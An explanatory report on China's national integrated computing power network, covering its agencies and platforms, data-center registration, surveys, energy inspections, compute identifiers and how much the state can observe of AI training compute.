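# China's National Computing Power Network and What the State Can See of AI Training

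## What the national computing power network is and who runs it

The national integrated computing power network (全国一体化算力网) is a Chinese government program to link data centers across the country, so that officials can see how much processing capacity exists and customers in one province can run work on machines in another. Chinese documents call this capacity "computing power" (算力), while people who work on AI usually call it "compute". The network combines fast optical cable between data centers with software platforms where owners register their capacity, report how busy it is and offer it for rent.

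No single organization runs all of the network. The National Data Administration, under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the main economic planning agency), leads the overall program. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own set of platforms, the science ministry backed another for supercomputers, and the three state-owned telecom companies sell compute through theirs.

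The network only partly resembles the power grid, to which officials like to compare it. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) points out that the network sends users' data and tasks to the chips, whereas the grid sends electricity to users. Zhang Xianghong, who heads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, told the newspaper that remote surgery needs something like an ambulance lane, while training a large AI model can wait in line. Training is therefore one of the easier jobs to send to a distant province.

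### Chips, speeds and totals

*智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report by MIIT's research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院), divides compute into general-purpose computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. General-purpose computing runs websites, databases and office software on ordinary processors. Supercomputing mostly serves scientific simulation. Intelligent computing (智算) uses graphics processors (GPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of such multiplications. An intelligent computing center (智算中心) is a data center built around these chips.

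The owner of a computing facility states its capacity as a speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* defines a one-exaflop system as one that can complete a quintillion (10^18) operations per second. Chinese notices more often use the petaflop, a thousandth of an exaflop, and shorten PFLOPS to "P". They also count in units of ten thousand (万), which confuses readers of English. For example, Lian (2026) puts the capacity of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, at "12.5万P", which is 125,000 PFLOPS, or 125 EFLOPS.

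A speed in FLOPS also depends on how many digits the chip keeps in each number. AI chips run faster at lower precision, so the same hardware can have several ratings. Chinese figures for intelligent computing usually use 16-bit precision, and carefully written documents state this. For example, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) set a target of 1,000 "PFLOPS (FP16)" for the city's public AI computing platform. Supercomputer rankings traditionally use 64-bit numbers. A total that mixes the two is close to meaningless unless someone first converts the figures to the same precision.

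Training compute, unlike computing speed, is the total number of operations performed over a training run, which may last weeks or months. Multiplying speed by time gives this total. *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a billing unit that the Chinese cloud company Jiuzhang Yunji modeled on the kilowatt-hour. One unit is 312 trillion operations per second for one hour, and it costs 18 yuan. That speed is the 16-bit rating of a single Nvidia A100 chip, and an hour at that speed comes to about 1.1 × 10^18 operations.

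The same calculation works for a whole center. A center rated at 1,000 P, equivalent to about 3,200 A100s, would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations if it ran at its full rated speed for 30 days. (Real training runs get well under the rated speed, often less than half.) A center ten times the size would reach the same total in three days. Rated capacity therefore limits how much training a site could do in a given time, but it doesn't show whether any training happened there. The chips are often idle. Fang Lei, the chairman of Jiuzhang Yunji, told Wang and Yang that most customers other than the makers of foundation models struggle to use more than 20 percent of their GPU capacity on a single business application. Fang sells a remedy for this, so his figure may be too low.

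### How the policy developed

The NDRC and three other agencies set out the idea in May 2021 and launched it in February 2022 under the name "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算). Huanqiu (环球网), in *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023), explains that about 80 percent of working data centers stood in or near the rich, crowded cities with the most users, where running costs are high, while the west had land, renewable energy and a climate that lowers cooling costs. The 2022 project mainly added locations, with the government naming eight regions as national computing hubs and ten data-center clusters within them.

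In October 2023, MIIT and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of total compute by 2025, with intelligent computing making up 35 percent. The plan also called for officials to monitor how full server racks were and to examine new projects more closely in areas where the overall rate fell below 50 percent. It proposed exploring platforms that schedule work across regions and a common way of identifying each pool of compute, two ideas that later became central.

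Two months later the NDRC, the National Data Administration and three other agencies issued implementation opinions (发改数据〔2023〕1779号) that made an integrated network the stated goal. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reported the aims for the end of 2025, including that the hubs account for 60 percent of new compute. The South China Morning Post also reported a requirement that green energy supply at least 80 percent of the computing centers' power. The National Data Administration, which was then new, now had a leading role in a field where MIIT was already active, which helps explain much of the later duplication of platforms.

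In May 2025, MIIT followed with the *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting compute that belongs to different owners. It covers common codes, interfaces and market rules, whereas the earlier documents mostly concern where to build. MIIT wanted the standards and the national, regional and industry platforms in place by 2026, and standardized connection of "public compute" (公共算力) across the country by 2028. The plan never defines "public compute", but in context it seems to mean capacity that a company offers to outside customers. That would exclude a cluster that an AI developer owns and keeps for itself. The missing definition matters because some of the biggest training runs take place on such clusters.

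The 15th Five-Year Plan, the country's main planning document for 2026 to 2030, then included the network. A Xinhua feature, *织就算力一张网* (2026), quotes the plan's commitment to strengthen nationwide monitoring and scheduling and to match supply with demand more precisely. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, placed the computing network among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, next-generation power grids, next-generation telecommunications, underground urban pipelines and logistics (*China bolsters construction of national computing network*, China Daily, 2026). This raised the network's standing and presumably its budget, but neither account of the decision mentions any new reporting duty for data-center owners. In May the National Data Administration included a faster buildout in its work plan for the year, according to *China to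 speed up development of nationwide computing network* (Cheng, 2026).

### Five systems with similar names

The Chinese press uses phrases such as "national platform" and "one network" for several different things. The table gives the Chinese names because the English translations vary between articles.

| System | Chinese name | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and scheduling platform | 全国一体化算力网监测调度平台 | National Data Administration; Pengcheng Laboratory hosts the test version |
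| China Computing Power Platform | 中国算力平台 | MIIT, through its research academy |
| Interconnection nodes | 算力互联互通节点 | MIIT and its provincial offices, with local operators |
| National Supercomputing Internet | 国家超算互联网 | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Telecom operators' platforms | e.g. 息壤 (China Telecom) | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom |

The monitoring and scheduling platform belongs to the National Data Administration's side of the program. It is meant to show where intelligent computing capacity is and how heavily it is used, and eventually to help send work to where there is spare capacity. It is not fully settled who operates it. In June 2026, People's Daily reported that the system was at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, and called it a "test platform". Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on the network's ecosystem, told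 the paper that it covered about 72 percent of national intelligent computing capacity. The platform was still described as a test system at the end of August, when Yicai (第一财经), in *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), reported the National Data Administration's announcement that more than 20 scheduling organizations had joined the "test and verification platform" (试验验证平台).

Pengcheng Laboratory seems to host the test system, and probably runs it day to day, while the National Data Administration seems to be responsible for the policy and for building the full version. Neither announcement names a formal operator for the full version. Other coverage, including the Xinhua feature and Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), omits the word "test" and so makes the platform sound more finished than it is. The scheduling half is especially unsettled.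 Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that whether the country needs a unified scheduling authority still has to be worked out in practice.

Pengcheng Laboratory already had its own network. According to 今日热点网's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026), a notice for an industry conference that the laboratory co-hosts, the laboratory announced a research project named China Computing Network (中国算力网, or C²NET) in May 2022 and a month later had linked more than 20 public AI computing centers with a combined capacity of about 2,300 P. China Computing Network has a similar name to the national network, but MIIT's interconnection plan lists it as one of several existing systems to bring up to a common standard.

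The China Computing Power Platform is MIIT's counterpart for monitoring. The ministry's research academy developed it, and it gathers data from platforms that the provinces run. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that ten provincial-level regions connected in August 2025. In September 2026 MIIT announced that all 31 had connected. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China "has achieved integrated, coordinated monitoring", which refers to this platform, not the one in Shenzhen. The connections are between government platforms, so they do not mean that every facility in the 31 regions sends data.

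*我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (Lin, 2026) describes the problems behind the project as scattered facilities, an unclear inventory, slow monitoring and poor coordination between regions. These are industrial planning concerns about expensive hardware that may be going to waste, and they do not include tracking AI developers. The platform also includes a marketplace called the "computing supermarket", which China Daily reports has more than 10,000 enterprise users, over 200 service providers and some 2,000 products.

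The interconnection nodes are MIIT's system for registering, listing and brokering compute from many owners. One national node sits above regional nodes and nodes for particular industries. The ministry had approved 17 regional nodes by mid-2026. The construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, divides the building of each regional node between companies and the provincial communications administrations, which are MIIT's regulatory arms in the provinces. The administrations build the parts that issue identification codes and monitor operations. Companies build the parts that deal with customers and connect suppliers, and the administrations and local industry departments organize that work.

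The National Supercomputing Internet grew out of the country's supercomputing centers. Construction began in April 2023 and the service opened in Tianjin a year later, offering more than 3,200 products from over 200 providers, according to China Daily's *Supercomputing network to boost digital economy*. Besides the expected uses in scientific computing and industrial simulation, the service included AI model training from the start. Its core node in Zhengzhou now runs tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator cards, so it closely resembles an intelligent computing center. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president at the Henan subsidiary of the supercomputer maker Sugon, says in the Xinhua feature that the node is also connected to the integrated national scheduling system.

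The telecom operators run their platforms as businesses. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province has 27 city-level data centers and 42 computing nodes built or under construction, and wants to bring other owners' idle capacity under the same scheduling software. China Telecom's cloud arm has a platform, Xirang (息壤), that connects and schedules compute from different places. These companies also appear in MIIT's nodes, where the construction plan lists basic telecom operators as resellers of compute and suppliers of private data lines. One cluster can therefore appear in two or three of the five systems, as the Zhengzhou node does, and adding their published totals would count some chips more than once.

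### How much compute, and where

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to figures MIIT gave at its September conference. That was up 177 percent in a year, which implies about 788 EFLOPS in June 2025. The 2023 action plan had implied only about 105 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 (35 percent of a total of 300 EFLOPS), but the two counts may use different numerical precision, so they may not be comparable. MIIT's plan for the communications sector, also released in September, sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030. Reaching it would take growth of roughly 40 percent a year from the June 2026 level, which looks cautious after a year in which capacity nearly tripled.

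A very large training run of 10^26 operations would occupy every AI chip in the official count for about 13 hours if all of them could work together at full rated speed, which they cannot. Spread over 100 days, the same run would need only about half a percent of national capacity at full rated speed, and perhaps one or two percent at realistic speeds.

Four of the eight hubs cover regions with heavy demand: Beijing and Tianjin with the surrounding province of Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the southern coastal belt of Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao, and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and energy are plentiful. The government has picked ten zones inside the hubs, called clusters, for large data centers. Planners have since added three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply,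 hence the "8+10+3" in recent articles.

People's Daily reports that the hubs held more than 80 percent of national intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026. The showpiece is Qingyang, in Gansu, which had no large server halls when planners chose it as a hub site in 2021. Its computing capacity had passed 110,000 P by the end of 2025, and the city expects more than 200,000 P by the end of 2026.

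Computing has mostly not moved west, because several of the hubs are in the east. According to the conference notice, a weaker source than a ministry's own statistics, the eastern provinces had 55.9 percent of intelligent computing capacity in June 2026 and the western ones had 32.6 percent. The notice also puts the national rack occupancy rate at 71.4 percent, which means more than a quarter of rack space was empty.

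All of these figures describe where chips are and how fast they could run. Identifying who rents the chips requires customer records, and identifying what those customers train requires still more information. A 1,000 P cluster rented for a month might train one model using around 10^24 operations, or it might spend the whole month answering chatbot questions and train no model. The Chinese government has put a great deal of work into finding out where the chips are. It is harder to tell from public documents how much the government also learns about who rents them and what they train.

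## How a data center enters the state's records

A Chinese data center can enter the government's records when its operator adds it to a national register, answers occasional surveys or sends data to a monitoring platform, or when it undergoes an energy inspection. Operators supply nearly all of the information themselves. The inspections come closest to an outside check, because they involve electricity bills and sometimes a site visit.

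### The register and its 250-kilowatt threshold

The register is part of MIIT's China Computing Power Platform. In 2024 MIIT ordered a survey of computing resources, and local offices passed the order on to companies. In Shanghai, the economy and informatization commission told data-center companies on January 6, 2025, to enter each center larger than 100 standard racks separately in the register and to update the details by January 13 (上海市经济信息化委, 2025). The notice mentions no penalty for leaving a center out.

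A standard rack is a unit of power equal to 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, half the level at which the European Union requires data centers to report their energy use. A single cabinet full of AI servers can draw 40 kilowatts or more, and seven such cabinets would require an entry.

Very little AI training fits below that threshold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in a research group's database of AI data centers, puts Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 170 megawatts and 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. AI chips typically run half as fast at 16-bit precision, so the campus has about 80,000 P in Chinese terms. At the same ratio of computing power to electricity, 250 kilowatts supports about 120 P. A center of that size would take roughly 26 years at full rated speed to perform 10^26 operations. Finishing in 100 days, at a more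 realistic third of the rated speed, would require nearly 300 such sites with very fast links between them. Newer Nvidia chips perform more operations per kilowatt, but not enough to change the conclusion.

The threshold mostly exempts what Chinese planners call edge data centers, which handle jobs that need a near-instant response. An official glossary on the Beijing government's website defines them as sites with no more than 100 standard racks, located near their users. Any site big enough to train a large model should therefore be in the register if its owner follows the rules.

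### The 2025 survey

Three months later, the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a second national survey. The Shanghai commission's notice of April 17, 2025 went to telecom operators, cloud companies and owners of computing infrastructure. Companies had to describe their facilities as of midnight at the end of March 31 and reply by April 22. They handed in two stamped paper copies and a USB drive, although MIIT's online register already existed. The agencies may not have trusted the register, or the NDRC and the National Data Administration may not have had full access to it.

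The survey covered sites already built, under construction or still planned. For each one, companies reported:

- basic details, investment, and progress in construction and operation
- computing resources and total capacity
- the number of chips and the share made in China
- standard racks and the share of them in use
- designed energy efficiency and the share of green electricity

Officials can learn much more from chip counts than from rack counts. If a site reports 10,000 chips and 3,120 P, its chips average 312 trillion operations per second, the rating of Nvidia's A100. The commission listed nothing about customers or the models they train, although "operation" is a broad heading. It also limited the survey to general-purpose and intelligent computing, which may or may not include sites like the AI-heavy supercomputing node in Zhengzhou.

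The rules on accuracy were stricter than in January. Companies bore primary responsibility for their figures and could not change them after filing except in special circumstances. The commission said it would set up a system to trace bad data and hold people accountable, but specified no fines. It also banned companies from leaking or selling the survey data.

### Automated monitoring

Capacity is growing so fast that a survey goes out of date within months. In January 2026 MIIT ordered a move toward continuous data collection. Securities Daily reporter 李 (2026) identifies the order as a General Office notice on "comprehensively carrying out automated monitoring" of computing power (关于全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作的通知). According to the state broadcaster CCTV, the ministry wanted automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provincial-level regions and at "key computing companies" (重点算力企业) by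 the end of 2026. The regions and companies were to join in two batches through the China Computing Power Platform, with checks on data quality.

Neither account lists the indicators or names the key companies. If the key companies include AI developers such as DeepSeek or ByteDance, the ministry could be receiving data from clusters that these companies reserve for their own use. If they are only telecom operators and commercial data-center landlords, the ministry might receive no data from those clusters, even when they are in the register.

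The ministry's research academy had been working on the platform with industry since 2017. *算得快更要用得好*, a 2025 article by China Securities Journal, describes a monitoring system that collects data on facilities to form a "single ledger of computing resources" (算力资源一本账). Zhu reported that, as of August 2025, the goal was to connect all 31 provincial-level regions by 2028. The January notice set an earlier deadline, and MIIT announced in September 2026 that all 31 had been connected.

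He Baohong, the academy's chief engineer, told Xinhua that the authorities can now establish how much compute the country has and monitor its operation. His statement describes what the system can do and leaves open how complete its data are. The announcement did not mention the key companies, whose deadline is the end of December 2026. According to CCTV's report on the announcement, Zhong Zhihong, MIIT's chief engineer, listed improvements to the platform among the work still to be done.

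### Energy inspections

Energy inspectors check data centers, as they do steel mills and cement plants, to enforce efficiency rules that have nothing to do with AI. MIIT's 2024 handbook for these inspections, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册*, covers large data centers and other major users of electricity, with a suggested minimum of 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, or an average draw of about 1.1 megawatts. Shanghai checks compliance with energy limits at all sites above 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts, a threshold that also appears in the commission's 2025 inspection notice. For 2026 and 2027, MIIT wants inspections to reach, in principle, every company in a group of industries that includes computing facilities, according to the ministry's newspaper, 中国电子报 (2026).

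The company first files a report on itself. An inspection body then reviews the report for gaps and contradictions and, under the handbook's procedure, visits the site. Inspectors check the meters, the original readings, the monthly energy reports and the bills. They copy or photograph the evidence and can question staff. A company manager and the inspectors then sign the findings. Electricity bills come from a third party, so they are harder to fake than an entry in the register. Not every center gets a visit, however. Shanghai's commission planned only "targeted" visits in 2026, after reviewing the reports.

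On the report form, the company gives its electricity use for each month, with a separate figure for computing equipment, along with the number of cabinets and servers and the split between GPU and ordinary servers. It ticks a box to show whether it rents out cabinets, sells compute or uses the site itself. It also enters the center's line of work, for which the handbook's examples include "AI training" (人工智能训练), "AI inference" and "scientific computing". Neither of Shanghai's survey notices lists an item for line of work. But the company enters only a word or two for the whole center, without naming customers or models, and "mixed" is one of the suggested answers.

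The form also makes it possible to use monthly electricity bills to put a rough ceiling on how much training a site could have done, though its designers probably did not intend this. At the ratio of computing speed to power that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, a kilowatt-hour supports at most about 1.7 × 10^18 operations at 16-bit precision. An 800-rack center running at full power for 30 days would use 1.44 million kilowatt-hours, enough for at most about 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

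Inspectors choose sites by power use, whether or not they sell compute, so private clusters come under the same rules. The Shanghai commission's notice for 2026 names 94 facilities above the threshold. They include sites for Tencent and Alibaba, and two buildings of an AI computing center run by the Chinese AI company SenseTime. A separate list of industrial sites due for efficiency inspections has 17 more computing facilities. The commission published these names even though, a year earlier, it had banned companies from leaking their survey data. The lists give the legal owner of each building, which is not always the company that uses it. For example, Tencent's AI computing center is listed under Shanghai Longrui Information Technology (上海珑睿信息科技有限公司), and only the facility's name connects it to Tencent.

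### What "connected" means

The National Data Administration publishes the share of China's intelligent computing capacity that is connected to its monitoring and scheduling platform. CGTN (2026), China's English-language state broadcaster, reported that 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS, measured at 16-bit precision, were connected at the end of March 2026. Officials often repeat the resulting figure of 72 percent.

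To calculate that percentage, officials must have known about the other 510,000 PFLOPS from another source, presumably the surveys. Capacity that nobody reported is missing from both numbers, so the true share could be lower. A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations, at a third of rated speed, would use only about 7 percent of the capacity that officials know about but haven't connected.

The platform's 72 percent share is also hard to maintain. MIIT's total for the end of June was 2,185 EFLOPS, about 305 more than the March figure. If the two agencies count the same way, the platform had to add about 220 EFLOPS in three months to keep its share.

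Neither agency has published a definition of "connected", but local documents give some idea of what it can involve. In 2026, Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited suppliers to apply to join the city's platforms. Applicants had to promise to connect, to report the type and amount of their compute, and to provide a stable service. Companies with clusters were not required to apply. Some cities collect more. The interface specification for Xiamen's scheduling platform provides for daily reports that include business indicators, which the section on city platforms discusses.

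The size of MIIT's archive also suggests that its records describe whole facilities or clusters, perhaps hourly or daily, rather than individual chips. The ministry says the China Computing Power Platform has accumulated "several billion" monitoring records (数十亿条). The sales estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, add up to more than four million AI chips in the country. If each chip sent one reading a minute, they would produce about six billion readings a day, so the platform can't have been storing minute-by-minute data from individual chips for long.

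A connection therefore shows that an owner has agreed to report and that some data arrive, but not that officials can see individual jobs or send work to the machines.

### How far to trust the totals

ChinaTalk's article also provides an estimate to compare with the official total. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. It estimates that Chinese users have about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally from foreign companies, 452,000 smuggled in and 904,000 made by Chinese companies, or roughly 1.8 million in all. An H100 performs just under one PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so the official figure for March 2026 equals about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

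The two counts are very close given how different their methods are, though this may be partly luck. The 90 percent range for smuggled chips alone runs from 193,500 to 1,345,000, and the article counts all chips sold, including any that have since failed or never left the warehouse. Still, the match makes it unlikely that the official total is several times too high or too low.

The growth rate is less reliable. MIIT reported 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put the total at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year. The difference is equivalent to adding about 810,000 H100s in six months. By ChinaTalk's estimates, smugglers brought in about 312,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2025, and Chinese companies had made only about 904,000 in total. New chips can hardly explain the whole increase, so some of it probably came from counting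 existing machines, perhaps because of the spring survey, or from a difference in how the two agencies count.

The totals also rest on peak ratings. A site's capacity is its number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's advertised speed, and some manufacturers advertise a figure twice as high that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always deliver their promised performance. Occupancy rates have a similar weakness, because under MIIT's inspection handbook a cabinet counts as in use when it is full of equipment that is switched on and running, however little work it is doing.

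Double counting is mainly a problem for local figures. Chongqing's government wants 100,000 P of "schedulable" AI compute by 2027 and plans to reach that partly by using machines in Xinjiang, far to the northwest. The same chips could then count toward both Chongqing's target and Xinjiang's total. A register with one entry per facility should prevent this at the national level.

Targets like Chongqing's also give local officials a reason to overstate their figures. Officials in areas where fewer than half the racks are in use have another reason, because the 2023 action plan called for closer examination of new projects there. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason to underreport, since a leak could expose them and their suppliers to US enforcement. That risk may be one reason for the ban on leaking survey data. But if none of these owners had reported their chips, the remaining chips in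 ChinaTalk's count would total less than 1.4 million H100-equivalents, well short of the official total. Either most of these owners report, or exaggeration elsewhere happens to make up the difference.

Electricity use provides a looser check. China had 10.85 million standard racks in operation in June 2025, with a combined rating of about 27 gigawatts. Computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours that year, according to 中国电子报, or an average of 19 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads take nearly a third of that, so the computing equipment drew about 14 gigawatts, or half the rated power. This seems reasonable, since many racks are empty and servers rarely run at full power. But the check is not much help with AI capacity. At Horinger's efficiency, 1,590 EFLOPS would need only about 3.4 gigawatts, so a 30 percent error in the EFLOPS figure would be too small to notice in the national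 total.

Satellite images are the best outside evidence about individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used the cooling equipment visible at the Horinger campus to estimate how much heat it could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one zone whose buildings looked nearly identical but had few cooling towers. They checked for activity by looking for water vapor above the towers and colored blurs that show a fan is turning. They assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. They estimated that about 81,000 H100-equivalents were in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

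That is about 80,000 P, nearly two-thirds of the 125,000 P that Lian reported for the whole city of Hohhot, where the campus is. The two figures are compatible, but the top of Cottier and Bye's range is higher than the city's total. The comparison also depends on the date, because the campus roughly doubled in size between May and August 2026. The estimate relies partly on Chinese reporting, since Epoch AI scaled its figures down using a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the surrounding development zone. An outsider can therefore tell whether an official figure for a single site is plausible but could easily miss an error of 50 percent.

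Even a perfect register of Chinese data centers would miss the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates this at about one million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than a third of all the compute available to them. The author doubts that companies can use it for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disagreed in the comments and seems to be right. During training the chips need fast links to one another, not to the engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou, so a Chinese company could train a large model in Malaysia, entirely outside the register.

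## How capacity is labeled, pooled and scheduled

Officials learn that a data center exists when it is registered, but customers still need a way to find and rent its chips, and MIIT designed the interconnection system to provide one. In its explanation of the May 2025 action plan, the ministry's telecom bureau described a system in which customers could look up compute from many owners and use it remotely through common interfaces. The bureau hoped this would raise utilization, which it considered too low, and match supply more closely to demand.

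Much of the action plan concerns market rules. MIIT wanted common ways to measure, price and trade compute, and encouraged companies to sell it by the "card-hour" (卡时), meaning one AI chip for one hour. It also wanted owners to open interfaces that let others check what was available.

### One national node, 17 regions and 38 industries

MIIT's "1+M+N" structure consists of national, regional and industry nodes. The national node was already running when the ministry invited applications for the others in February 2026. The ministry named the 17 regional nodes on August 28, according to 西安发布's *陕西入选国家算力互联互通区域节点* (2026). Shaanxi's communications administration applied for the province, and its node's builders include a state data company and the local branch of China Telecom. In Guizhou, the three telecom operators and the provincial power grid will run the node together, according to *Guizhou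 named among first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026).

Hebei's node opened in September, and 每经网's *国家算力互联互通区域（湖北）节点即将启动* (2026) gave November as the launch date for Hubei's. Hubei already had a working platform, but Hubei Daily's *湖北搭建国家算力互联互通“立交桥”* (2026) noted in October that the national authorities had not yet issued operating rules for regional nodes.

The industry nodes are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 MIIT chose 38 of them from 245 applications by groups of companies, according to 朱 and 李 (2026), in *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布*. MIIT listed them as nodes to "cultivate" (培育), and the winner for the power-grid industry expects to finish building its node in 2027. Some of the industries are narrow, such as reservoir management, which has one of Hebei's three nodes.

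The construction plan gives each regional node six core systems and each industry node four.

| System | What it does | Who builds it in a regional node | Also in industry nodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service center | Handles registration, trading and customers' requests | Companies | Yes |
| Identifier management | Issues identifiers and looks them up | Communications administration | No |
| Resource aggregation | Connects to suppliers' machines | Companies | Yes |
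| Compute selection | Finds suitable capacity and network routes | Companies | Yes |
| Operation and safety monitoring | Collects business information | Communications administration | No |
| Security | Scans for vulnerabilities and assesses risks | Not specified | Yes |

The two systems that industry nodes lack are the regulators', so each industry node has to connect to a regional node and accept local supervision.

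### From registration to a match

The Guoxin No. 1 (国芯一号) computing center is in the mountains of Zhuxi County, Hubei. Its general manager, Lü Xiaochen, told Hubei Daily that finding customers used to be hard, and expects the regional node to make it easier. Under the construction plan, a center like this would put a pool of chips on the market as follows.

1. The center registers at the regional service center, which verifies it as a supplier.
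2. The identifier system gives the pool a unique code, the compute identifier.
3. After filing at the national node, the identifier enters the regional library. The pool has now "entered the network and the market" (入网入市).
4. The aggregation system connects to the center's own software through a standard interface.
5. A customer sends the service center a request. The service center searches the aggregation system for suitable capacity and the selection system for a network route.

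A telecom company can then open a dedicated line between the customer and the chips. Companies register separately if they want to resell the center's compute. These resellers may be cloud companies, telecom operators or the node's own operator, and they are responsible for distributing the customer's job and making sure it runs. "Scheduling" therefore mostly means brokering, and the workflow has no step where a node takes over a supplier's machines.

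Some platforms also choose where a job runs. According to *智能算力服务研究报告*, the 2026 report on compute services by MIIT's research academy, customers of Hubei's platform can submit a model-training job directly, and the software picks a site based on cost, time, security, network delay or the use of green electricity.

The academy goes further in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), its proposed architecture for the whole system. Every job would carry a file stating who it belongs to, what chips it needs and where it should preferably run, along with a task number for tracking it. The construction plan does not require such a file.

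A supplier can also join in stages, as China Mobile did in Sichuan. It first assigned identifiers to its compute in the province and installed gateways so that the regional platform could monitor that compute. It then marked which part was available for scheduling, and finally sold that part through a joint online store. The compute-services report lists more than 540 PFLOPS connected, over 20 configurations on sale and a little over ten customers. Officials get information about the machines at the first stage, before outside customers can use them.

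### What the identifier records

The action plan specifies that an identifier should encode a resource's owner, industry, location, type and specification. Identifiers apply to general-purpose, AI and supercomputing hardware, and to virtual machines and other software services. The academy compares the identifier to a web address. In its architecture report, the address can identify a resource by city, by server and even by individual chip, and the description includes the service on offer, such as AI training or cloud desktops.

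"AI training" in an identifier means the owner offers the machines for training. It doesn't show that anyone is training a model on them, and none of the listed fields describes the customer.

Capacity and availability change constantly, so a code issued once would soon mislead buyers. In *面向算力互联网的算力标识符体系设计*, 刘 and colleagues (2026) propose a system that collects the descriptions, keeps checking them and authenticates the parties. Most of them work at the academy, which is also helping to build the real system.

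By December 2025 the national node had gathered 1.02 million identifiers from 136 suppliers, covering 117 EFLOPS, according to the architecture report. That averages about 115 trillion operations per second per identifier, roughly a third of one Nvidia A100. Some machines may appear twice because the count combines a list of all compute with a list of available compute, but even double the average is less than one A100. Many identifiers must therefore belong to virtual machines or ordinary servers, and a large AI cluster could have thousands of identifiers.

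### Monitoring through gateways

A gateway connects a supplier's system to the network. It translates between the supplier's software and the common format, directs requests, and reports on the machines connected through it. The national node manages these gateways.

Under the construction plan, the monitoring system uses the gateways to collect "business information" (业务信息) in real time from four places:

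- the resource side, where suppliers run the machines
- the platform side, meaning the node itself
- the scheduling side, where resellers place jobs
- the application side, where companies sell finished services such as AI applications or cloud phones

The regional node passes all of this to the national node for what the plan calls management of the whole market process. A resold job should leave traces with both the supplier and the reseller, so the national node could in principle compare the two and notice a false report.

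The plan doesn't list the fields that make up business information, which could range from a daily count of orders to a record of every job. A supplier can also rent out chips without going through a node. In that case a gateway might show that the chips were busy, but the node would have no matching order.

### What "public" compute leaves out

The construction plan's list of participants suggests that "public compute" means capacity offered to outside customers. The plan defines a resource provider as an organization that supplies computing capacity to users, such as a data-center or internet-access company. An AI developer that trains models only on its own chips therefore has nothing to register.

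"Public" compute can belong to private companies. Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, which all develop AI models, have connected some capacity to Shanghai's municipal platform, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), another report by the academy. The capacity they rent out falls under the plan, but whatever they keep for their own models apparently does not, and the plan does not call for them to report how much they keep. MIIT's goal for 2026 was to connect the public compute of the country's leading suppliers, so it could meet the goal without connecting any in-house training cluster.

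Long leases are a harder case. A landlord that rents a whole building of chips to one developer for three years is supplying a user, and the building could receive an identifier. But its capacity would never show up as available, and the landlord would have little reason to join a marketplace.

Joining seems to be voluntary at the national level, where the action plan mostly "encourages" and "guides" companies. Shanghai is pushing harder. According to the compute-services report, the city relies on strict safety supervision (强监管) to bring computing centers into the system and requires scheduling platforms to file new business with regulators. The report doesn't explain what happens to a center that stays out.

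### How much capacity is on the platforms

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) puts China's AI capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. The national node's 117 EFLOPS was at most about 7 percent of that. The 136 connected suppliers are about 2 percent of the more than 7,000 organizations that own or supply compute in China, according to the architecture report.

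The National Data Administration's monitoring platform reaches much further, at 72 percent, because it only has to monitor the machines. Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory said that monitoring serves as the network's "eyes" and has to come before scheduling (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*).

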